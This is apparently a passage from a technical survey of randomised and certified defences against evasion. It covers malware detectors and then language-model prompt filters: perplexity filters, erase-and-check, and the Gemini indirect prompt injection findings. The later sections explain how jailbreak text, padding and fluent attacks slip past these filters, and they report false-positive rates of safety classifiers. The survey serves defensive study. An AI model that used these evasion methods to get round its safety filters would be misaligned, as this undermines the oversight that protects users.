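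The noise doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the network. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the average output with noise is the same as the output without it. Under this assumption, any altered image that fools the original network also fools the noisy one on average. An attacker with a copy of the network can therefore ignore the noise and prepare the attack without sending any queries. The defence makes the network's weak points harder to find through queries but doesn't remove them.

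Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Their own defence adds a small random value to every pixel and then reduces the number of colours. In the first tests, the attacker designed attacks for the network without knowing about the defence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, colour reduction alone gave an average accuracy of 30.6% under these attacks. Adding randomness raised this to 68.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 69.4% to 63.0%.

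They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and used averaging where needed. None of the three random defences in the study stopped the attack, but the randomness made the attacker work harder. Without it, the attacker needed fewer than 20 rounds of calculation to make the network 80% confident in the wrong answer. Against the study's own defence, the attacker needed about 45 rounds to reach only 60% confidence, and about 140 with twice the randomness. The attacker also had to make larger changes to the image.

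Sharad and colleagues suggest that this extra effort may be enough of a defence when the attacker has little time or can make only very small changes. Malware authors often have neither limitation, since they can spend days preparing a file and can add a lot of unused content as long as the program still works. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also do the extra calculations in private, without the repeated queries that might raise an alarm.

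## Voting over random subsets to obtain guarantees

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. A vote over many random selections can support a certificate that holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power, as long as the attacker's change stays within the certified size.

### Randomised ablation

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) developed a method of this kind for images. It keeps k of an input's d features (pixels), hides the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this with many random selections and takes the majority decision, whereas random feature nullification draws only one mask per decision. The method also hides features during training so that the classifier learns to work with partial inputs.

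Suppose the attacker changes r features. A selection that contains none of them looks the same before and after the attack, so the classifier gives it the same vote. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k features out of d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all the changed features. The share of selections with at least one changed feature is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The attack can change only these selections' votes, so no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. If a share p of the selections votes "malicious" before the attack, at least p − Δ does so afterwards. With two classes, "malicious" is certain to keep its majority if p − Δ is more than 0.5.

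If an attacker changes ten of a classifier's 1,000 features and each selection contains 50 features, about 60% of selections avoid all ten, so Δ is about 0.40. The defender can certify the decision if its true vote share is above about 0.90. If each selection contains 200 features, only 11% avoid the changed ones, and Δ is about 0.89. In the worst case, an attack could then cut even a unanimous vote to 11%, so the defender can't certify any decision.

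| Features per selection | Largest shift in the vote, ten features changed | Vote share needed to certify | Most changes that a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 59.6% | 66 |
| 20 | 18.4% | 68.4% | 33 |
| 50 | 40.3% | 90.3% | 13 |
| 100 | 65.3% | impossible | 6 |
| 200 | 89.4% | impossible | 3 |

Smaller selections limit the attacker's influence but give the classifier less evidence for each vote. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. The last column shows how many changed pixels they could allow while still certifying a correct decision on at least half of the test images.

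| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 pixels |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

Keeping more pixels, up to about 45, increased both accuracy and the certified change. Beyond that, most fragments already received the right vote, and keeping more pixels mainly let the attacker affect more of them.

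The loss of accuracy was greater on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network, and the median certified change was seven pixels. On the larger photographs in ImageNet, accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network, with a certified change of 16 pixels.

The certificate is conservative because it is calculated as if every selection with a changed pixel switches its vote. Levine and Feizi's attack on the version that keeps 45 pixels had to change a median of 31 pixels, although the median certificate covered only eight. A stronger attack might need to change fewer.

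Sequence features make this kind of certificate much weaker. Replacing one byte can change ten 5-gram features, so a certificate for ten changed features may cover only one replaced byte.

### How many votes are enough

There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 1,000, so the defender has to estimate the vote share from a random sample. If the sample overestimates the share, the certificate could be too strong. The defender therefore replaces p with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with a chosen probability.

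Suppose 93% of the sampled selections vote "malicious", and the certificate requires 90.3%. The lower bound on the true share, at 95% confidence, is about 87% with 100 sampled selections, which is too low, and about 91.5% with 1,000, which is enough.

For each image, Levine and Feizi ran the classifier on 1,000 selections to find the majority class and another 10,000 to calculate the bound. The second sample has to be new because the majority class in the first may have won partly by luck. At their 95% confidence level, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the vote is too close, the classifier abstains, and the defender needs another way to decide, as with PDFrate's uncertain files.

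A malware detector wouldn't need the larger sample for every incoming file. An attacker changes the file before sending it, so the defender never sees the original. If the detector rates the incoming file harmless, a certificate only shows that the detector would also rate every similar file harmless, perhaps including the unaltered malware. Certificates are more useful for testing how large a change to known malware a detector can withstand. In everyday use, the detector only has to estimate the majority vote, although that may still take 1,000 runs.

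### Deleting bytes at random

Randomised ablation covers changes to existing features, but malware authors can also insert and remove bytes. One byte inserted at the start of a file shifts all the others, so a comparison by position would count almost the whole file as changed. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by deleting bytes instead of hiding them. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with a fixed probability and closes the gaps. A classifier then labels each shortened copy, and each label counts as a vote.

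Suppose the attacker inserts X into ABCDE to make ABXCDE. Deleting B and X from the new string leaves ACDE, and so does deleting B from the original. If the random deletion removes X, the new string produces the same copies as the original, with the same probabilities.

If the method deletes each byte with probability q, it removes all r inserted bytes with probability qʳ. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for any combination of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. If a share p of the copies votes for a class before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

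p − 1 + qʳ

With two classes and a simple majority, the defender can therefore certify up to

r = log(1.5 − p) / log q

edits, rounded down. If the method deletes 99.5% of the bytes, a vote share of 80% certifies 71 edits, 95% certifies 119 and a unanimous vote certifies 138. As with randomised ablation, the defender has to replace p with a lower confidence bound.

Huang and colleagues used MalConv as the classifier and set the false positive rate at 0.5%. They ran their main tests on 13,904 Windows programs, about half of them malicious.

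| Bytes deleted | Accuracy without attack | Median certified edits | Median share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |

With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, they could certify a correct decision against 128 edits for 91% of the files. They suggest that MalConv can work with so little of each file because some evidence, such as byte frequencies, survives random deletion, or because the same evidence occurs in several places. Byte frequencies would be a poor basis for security, since the attack on PAYL used padding to change them.

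Accuracy dropped only slightly, but the share of malware missed rose more. Ordinary MalConv missed 1.8% of malicious files, while the version with 99.5% deletion missed 6.8%. Accuracy fell further on a second data set, VTFeed, which contains files from VirusTotal. It dropped from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% deletion (a median of 22 certified edits) and to 86.9% with 99% deletion (a median of 68).

The defender can certify larger changes to malware by requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file. When Huang and colleagues lowered the requirement from 50% of the votes to 5%, the median certificate rose from 137 edits to 578 for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones. They kept the false positive rate at 0.5% by making the voting classifier stricter about calling a file malicious, and the share of missed malware hardly changed. This trade-off suits most defenders, because attackers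 have little reason to get a harmless file flagged.

The method takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each file for the decision and another 4,000 for the confidence bound. With 95% deletion, certifying the main test set took 65 hours of processing, or about 17 seconds per file, while ordinary MalConv classified the whole set in five minutes. Certifying the larger VTFeed test set took 500 hours.

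Randomised ablation took 210 hours on the main test set, probably because hidden bytes still take up space, whereas deletion makes the copies shorter. More efficient code could make RS-Del considerably faster. For a 1 MB file, creating 1,000 copies with 99% of the bytes deleted took about nine seconds, but classifying them took less than a tenth of a second.

### Certified edits and real edits

A certificate for 128 edits is useful against some simple evasion. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, on a sample of the VTFeed programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could disable most matches with a small edit.

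However, malware authors can change far more than 128 bytes without breaking a program. Huang and colleagues tested five published attacks, this time with 97% deletion, which can certify at most 22 edits. Each cell in the last two columns gives the success rate on the main data set and then on VTFeed. The attacker knew the whole detector in the third and fourth rows and could only query it in the others.

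| Attack | Median edit | Success against ordinary MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Changes unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Overwrites unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Appends sections of harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

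Even with 99.5% deletion, typical certificates would guarantee protection against only the two header attacks, which almost never worked on ordinary MalConv either. Random deletion often helped against the larger attacks too, but in two cases it made them more successful.

The 54.1% in the last row also makes RS-Del look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues took the files that the same attack had produced against ordinary MalConv and tested them on RS-Del, and 99.6% evaded detection. The attacker didn't need to query RS-Del to achieve this.

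Huang and colleagues compare this padding attack to adding good words to spam. Random deletion, like random feature nullification, removes padding and evidence of malware at the same rate. Voting over more copies would estimate the result more precisely, but it wouldn't change the ratio of padding to evidence.

### Splitting the features into separate groups

A defender can also get a guarantee without random sampling by splitting the features into groups that don't overlap and training one classifier on each group. Each changed feature then affects only one vote, so r changed features can corrupt at most r votes.

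*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 900 features split into nine groups of 100, with one classifier per group. Suppose eight of the nine classifiers vote "malicious". Changing three features can switch at most three votes, so the detector still flags the file by at least five votes to four. A fourth change could reverse that majority. The certificate therefore covers up to three changes, even if the attacker knows the groups. Computing it takes only nine classifier runs and requires no confidence bound.

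Random selections can in principle withstand slightly more changes than separate groups. A unanimous vote over all possible selections of 100 features out of 900 can withstand five changes, while nine unanimous classifiers with separate groups can withstand four. This is because some random selections contain several of the changed features, so the changes corrupt a smaller share of the votes. Mesterharm and colleagues prove that voting over all selections is the best possible arrangement for voters of a given size. But withstanding the extra change requires thousands of runs instead of nine.

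It is riskier to draw a small number of random selections once and keep them, as the random subspace method does. Some features will happen to appear in more selections than others, and a strong attacker can target those. The formula for Δ gives only an average in this case, so the defender has to count how many voters an attacker could affect by changing the worst set of r features.

Mesterharm and colleagues propose a scheme that avoids this unevenness. With features numbered 0 to 9, the first voter might use features 0, 4 and 8, the second 1, 5 and 9, the third 2, 6 and 0, and so on. Each feature then appears in exactly three of the ten voters.

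The defender can use ordinary test data to calculate how much an attacker could reduce accuracy. Mesterharm and colleagues trained 25 voters to recognise italic letters, with an error rate of about 6% on unaltered data. They counted the correct decisions that had a large enough lead in votes, and showed that an attacker who changed any five features of each test example could raise the error rate to at most 10%.

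*Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples* (Marcuzzi, 2019) builds forests of decision trees by splitting the features at random into separate groups and training one tree on each. It uses enough groups that the attacker can't affect half of the trees. If the attacker can change two features, this takes at least five groups. On a public spam data set, when the attacker changed two features, the forest's accuracy was 59.1 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary random forest, but only 8.1 points higher than that of a forest trained with the random subspace method. Restricting each tree to a few features seems to have mattered more than keeping the groups separate.

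A vote over more groups can withstand more changes, but each group has less evidence, and some may have almost none. SL2013, the PDF detector, had only eight features that malware couldn't easily do without. If a defender split its features into 17 groups, at most eight could contain one of these, so most voters would have to rely on features that are easier to change.

N-grams undermine this method as well, because replacing one byte may change 5-grams in all nine groups in the example, and so could corrupt every vote. The defender could instead divide the file into blocks of bytes and give each block to a different voter, but inserting one byte near the start would shift the contents of every later block. Huang and colleagues note that such a detector has a guarantee only against changes to limited regions of a file, and that many published attacks can get around it.

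### Recent certified malware detectors

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a detector for Windows programs that hides some features and adds random noise to others. It puts 2,381 features into groups of about 50. For each vote, it keeps a random 80% of the groups, hides the rest, and adds noise to 10% of the features it kept. It then classifies the program by majority over 50 votes.

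The new detector was 99.81% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 99.75% for an ordinary one. Giri and colleagues then altered the malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The new detector caught 99.86% of the altered files and the ordinary one caught 99.80%, so the attack was too weak to test the defence.

When 40% of the feature groups were also disturbed at random, the ordinary detector caught 84.1% and the new one caught 99.6%. However, the new detector had trained on similar disturbances, and no attacker had chosen the disturbances to evade detection.

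The certificate has a more serious problem. Because each vote uses 80% of the groups, an attacker who changes one group could affect about 80% of the votes, so the counting argument behind randomised ablation can't certify anything. Giri and colleagues instead use a formula for random noise:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the size of the noise, p is the lower confidence bound on the vote share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, σ is 0.3 and p is 0.78, which gives an R of about 0.23. R is a distance between two lists of feature values, not a number of edits. If one of the features is the file's size in bytes, appending one byte moves the file by a distance of 1, which is more than R.

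The formula comes from a proof about classifiers that add noise to every feature. In this detector, a given feature receives noise in only about 8% of the votes and appears unchanged in about 72%. A tiny change that moves a feature across a threshold in a decision tree could therefore switch up to 72% of the votes, which the formula doesn't account for. The method may still make the detector more robust, but the proof doesn't support the claimed guarantee.

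Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a limit on the size of the change doesn't suit malware. An altered image has to look right to a person, but nobody looks at a program's bytes. An attacker only has to keep the program working, so it makes more sense to limit which changes the attacker can make than how many.

Their guarantee extends the principle behind Fleshman and colleagues' ban on negative weights. It covers any classifier whose score never falls when a feature increases, as long as the attacker can only increase the features. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the program's source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. Byte frequencies don't qualify, because padding can lower them.

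They also prove that any classifier robust against a given set of changes is equivalent to one of this kind, after a suitable transformation of its features. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the transformation, so they designed a system, ERDALT, that learns one from examples of attacks. For example, if attackers replace calls to CreateFile with calls to the equivalent function CreateFileEx, ERDALT can learn to count the two together, as Li and Vorobeychik's spam filter did with synonyms.

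ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the training examples show every way an attacker can change the features. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe it as empirically robust, not certified. Their certified version with 40 features can withstand any amount of padding, which RS-Del can't. However, it offers no guarantee if an attacker has the source code and removes a single imported function. RS-Del would cover that removal if the change required no more than the certified number of byte edits.

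## Prompt filters for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can sometimes get an answer by adding text to the request. A prompt filter is a separate classifier that screens each request before the model answers. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that an attack then has to get past both the filter and the model's own training, and text that fools one may not fool the other. Perplexity filters look for improbable sequences in the prompt. The erase-and-check procedure runs a classifier on many shortened versions of the prompt, or on a random sample of them.

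### Perplexity as a measure of novelty

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between ten equally likely options.

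In an invented example, a request has four tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of 10. An attacker adds four tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001. The product for all eight tokens is 10⁻²⁰, and the perplexity rises to 10^(20/8), or about 316. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag this prompt.

The average also makes the filter vulnerable to padding. Adding twelve more ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, lowers the prompt's perplexity to about 40, and the prompt passes. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately. The four gibberish tokens have a perplexity of 10,000 on their own, however much ordinary text surrounds them.

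Perplexity is a finer version of Anagram's n-gram novelty. Anagram treats each n-gram as either familiar or new, while a language model gives it a probability. The model uses all the earlier text, not just the last few items, and can give a high probability to an ordinary sentence that nobody has written before. As with n-grams, one odd token can make the tokens after it harder to predict. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses perplexity to detect intrusions, much as Anagram used novelty. It trains a language model on normal system logs and flags any new entry that is too improbable given the earlier ones.

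### Two filters from 2023

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They used an automated attack to generate 1,407 prompts, most of which combined a harmful request with a long string of gibberish. They also collected 79 human-written attacks and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

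Some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Single words and short phrases often scored high, especially when they contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. Some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", got no valid score. They make sense only as part of a conversation, and the filter evaluated each message separately.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. The machine-generated attacks were long because they contained a complete request as well as the added text, while many harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. The table compares the detectors by F2 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the detection rate.

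| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-generated attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The two-feature classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test data. Judging by its scores, it raised only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. But the training and test data came from the same sources, and all the machine-generated attacks came from the same program. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real conversations would have been better.

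In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one that scored ten tokens at a time. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity that any harmful request reached without added text. At most 1% of the attacks passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. They then ran both filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for testing language models, using five models to calculate perplexity.

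| Model used to calculate perplexity | Harmless prompts rejected, plain filter | Harmless prompts rejected, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject about one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead, as Wang and colleagues had proposed for Anagram's alarms. When attackers anticipated the filter and also aimed for low perplexity, most prompts passed the plain filter, but the windowed filter still caught about 80%, which justified its extra false alarms. The prompts that passed were also less useful to the attacker, because it was hard for the program to find text that was both probable and effective.

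These false positive rates depend heavily on the threshold. *DecipherGuard* (2025) set its perplexity threshold at 106, the value that 1% of safe prompts exceeded. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a perplexity filter rejected only 0.62% of AlpacaEval prompts and none of the mathematics or code prompts. Newer language models were trained on much more code than GPT-2, which may explain part of the improvement. But a low false positive rate is useful only if the filter still catches attacks at the same threshold.

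### Why fluent text passes

A perplexity filter measures how unusual a prompt's wording is, so a harmful request in ordinary English can pass it. Jain and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds so that every harmful request without added text passed. They relied on the model to refuse those requests and used the filter only to catch added gibberish that would stop the model from refusing.

This division of labour fails when the added text is also fluent. Alon and Kamfonas's two-feature classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test data because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, since it would also have flagged the ordinary prompts. Later automated attacks also produced natural-looking text.

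Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found the same weakness when they tested defences for Google's Gemini models. Attackers hid instructions in material such as emails that Gemini read on a user's behalf. A perplexity filter worked on unreadable text but did poorly on readable text. It also risked false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. They also found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed set of attacks.

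Other filters look for unusual text without measuring the perplexity of the whole prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that evaluates individual tokens, which can help locate the added text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. Common words are usually one token each, while disguised or scrambled words break into many short tokens, which lowers the average. This requires very little computation, but it can't detect fluent text either.

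### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure that uses a safety classifier, which judges whether a request is harmful. In the simplest version, the procedure checks the full prompt, then erases up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks what remains after each erasure. It rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions. The procedure doesn't depend on the added text looking strange.

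Suppose an attacker adds the tokens XYZ to the harmful request ABCDE, and d is 4. The procedure checks five versions:

- ABCDEXYZ
- ABCDEXY
- ABCDEX
- ABCDE
- ABCD

The fourth version is the original request, ABCDE. If the classifier flags it, the procedure rejects the prompt, whatever X, Y and Z are. The same argument works for any request P with l tokens added at the end, if l is at most d. Erasing the last l tokens leaves P, so the procedure rejects the prompt if the classifier flags P. If the classifier's answers are partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to reject the altered prompt as the classifier is to flag P.

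This certificate is unusually easy to calculate because the defender only has to measure how many unaltered harmful requests the classifier flags, and doesn't need any examples of attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two classifiers. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. These percentages are also the certified detection rates for altered versions of the same requests. With only 120 requests, a perfect result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%.

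Erase-and-check can certify longer additions by requiring only one flagged version than it could with a majority vote. Randomised ablation needs a majority because it protects decisions in both directions. Kumar and colleagues show that if erase-and-check also required a majority of versions to be harmful, it could certify at most d/2 added tokens. With more than that, over half of the versions could contain some of the attacker's text, and the classifier might pass all of them. Requiring only one flagged version avoids this problem, but an added phrase can then easily get a harmless prompt rejected. Users have little reason to add such a phrase to their own prompts, but someone else could add one through a document that the model reads.

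The guarantee is also narrower than the 92% and 100% figures suggest. It covers only additions of up to d tokens to requests that the classifier detects in their original form. It doesn't cover rewording, and a long fictional story wrapped around a request could easily exceed the token limit.

### False positives from many checks

Attackers can also add text anywhere else in the prompt, not just at the end. The procedure then has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens to cover a single added block, or every possible combination of up to d tokens to cover scattered ones.

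As with repeated checks of a running program, false alarms add up. If the classifier wrongly flags each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability f, the chance of rejecting the prompt after m checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The table shows this for a 20-token prompt when the procedure erases up to six tokens.

| Position of the added text | Versions checked | False positives, f = 0.01% | False positives, f = 0.1% |
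|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| One block anywhere | 106 | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Single tokens anywhere | 60,460 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because erasing words can change a prompt's meaning. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" can become "How do I kill", and removing "not" from "Explain why people should not mix these chemicals" reverses its meaning. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by including shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. They also told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was incomplete.

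In their tests, false positives grew much more slowly than the formula predicts. When the added text could appear only at the end of the prompt, the procedure accepted more than 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, even when it erased up to 30 tokens. The table shows DistilBERT's results for the other two cases.

| Position of the added text | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
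|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 seconds |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Single tokens anywhere | 2 | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Single tokens anywhere | 4 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
| Single tokens anywhere | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

The harmless prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so erasing up to six tokens in any combination produces about 6,500 versions of a typical prompt. Yet the procedure wrongly rejected only one of the 120 prompts, so the classifier's mistakes on versions of the same prompt are far from independent. These versions resemble one another, and a classifier that labels one as harmless usually labels the others as harmless too. Llama 2, which had no training on shortened prompts, did worse as the number of versions grew.

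These prompts were also easy to classify. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write safe and useful prompts, and it produced questions about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. Few of them would look harmful with some words missing. A real filter also has to handle harmless questions about poisons, weapons and crime, which the classifier is closer to getting wrong even before any words are removed.

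Short prompts also kept the running time down. Erasing up to 30 tokens in one block took barely longer than erasing up to ten, because most of the prompts had far fewer than 30 tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, erasing every block of up to 20 tokens would require almost 20,000 checks.

### Checking a random sample

Kumar and colleagues also tested RandEC, which reduces computation by checking the full prompt and only a random sample of the shortened versions. It has no certificate, because the sample may leave out the version that matches the original request. The tests used a DistilBERT classifier and harmful requests with up to 20 tokens added at the end, which the attack program had chosen to fool this classifier.

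The classifier missed every harmful request with 20 added tokens when it checked only the full prompt. By also checking 30% of the shortened versions, RandEC caught more than 90% of these requests in less than 0.03 seconds each. It can't reject more harmless prompts than the full procedure, because it checks only some of the same versions.

A detection rate above 90% is surprisingly high when only 30% of the shortened versions are checked. If the classifier flagged only the version that matched the original request, checking six of the 20 versions would catch 30% of attacks. To catch about 92% with the same sample size, the classifier would have to flag six of the 20 versions. When the attack adds 20 tokens, every version except the one matching the original request still contains some of them, so the attack must often have stopped working before the procedure erased them all.

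An attacker who planned for RandEC might find text that keeps working when part of it is missing. Detection could then fall towards 30%, the chance that the sample includes the original request. If RandEC draws a new sample each time, repeated attempts also help the attacker, as they do against any defence that makes a fresh selection for each attempt.

Besides random sampling, Kumar and colleagues tested another time-saving method, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. After nine rounds, it caught more than 94% of the altered requests, in less than 0.06 seconds each, and wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. The results of both methods suggest that erasing the added text matters more than choosing at random what to erase.

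### Filters in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 experiments used small models that are now several generations old, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. More recent work focuses on classifiers that assess a prompt's meaning, which can catch fluent requests that a perplexity filter would miss. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two such classifiers on medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. When a classifier blocks a harmful question, the user gets a standard refusal, which can be less useful than the one the language model might have written.

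Technical subjects cause more false positives. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Combining such a classifier with erase-and-check could only increase false positives, because the procedure checks the original prompt as well as the shortened ones.

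Developers can screen prompts with less computation by using a second check only when the first is uncertain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal calculations. If the probe's score is within δ of its threshold, the system passes the query to a slower classifier based on a language model. Passing on only some of the queries gave the best results, and passing on more eventually increased the error rate. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a similar arrangement. Its filter blocks prompts with high scores and admits those with low scores. For prompts in between, it lets the language model write an answer and checks the answer before the user sees it.

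Erase-and-check could serve as the second check in a system like these. Its long running time would matter less because it would run on fewer prompts, but its certificate would cover only those prompts. If the attacker's added text lowers the first score far enough, the system admits the prompt without running erase-and-check.
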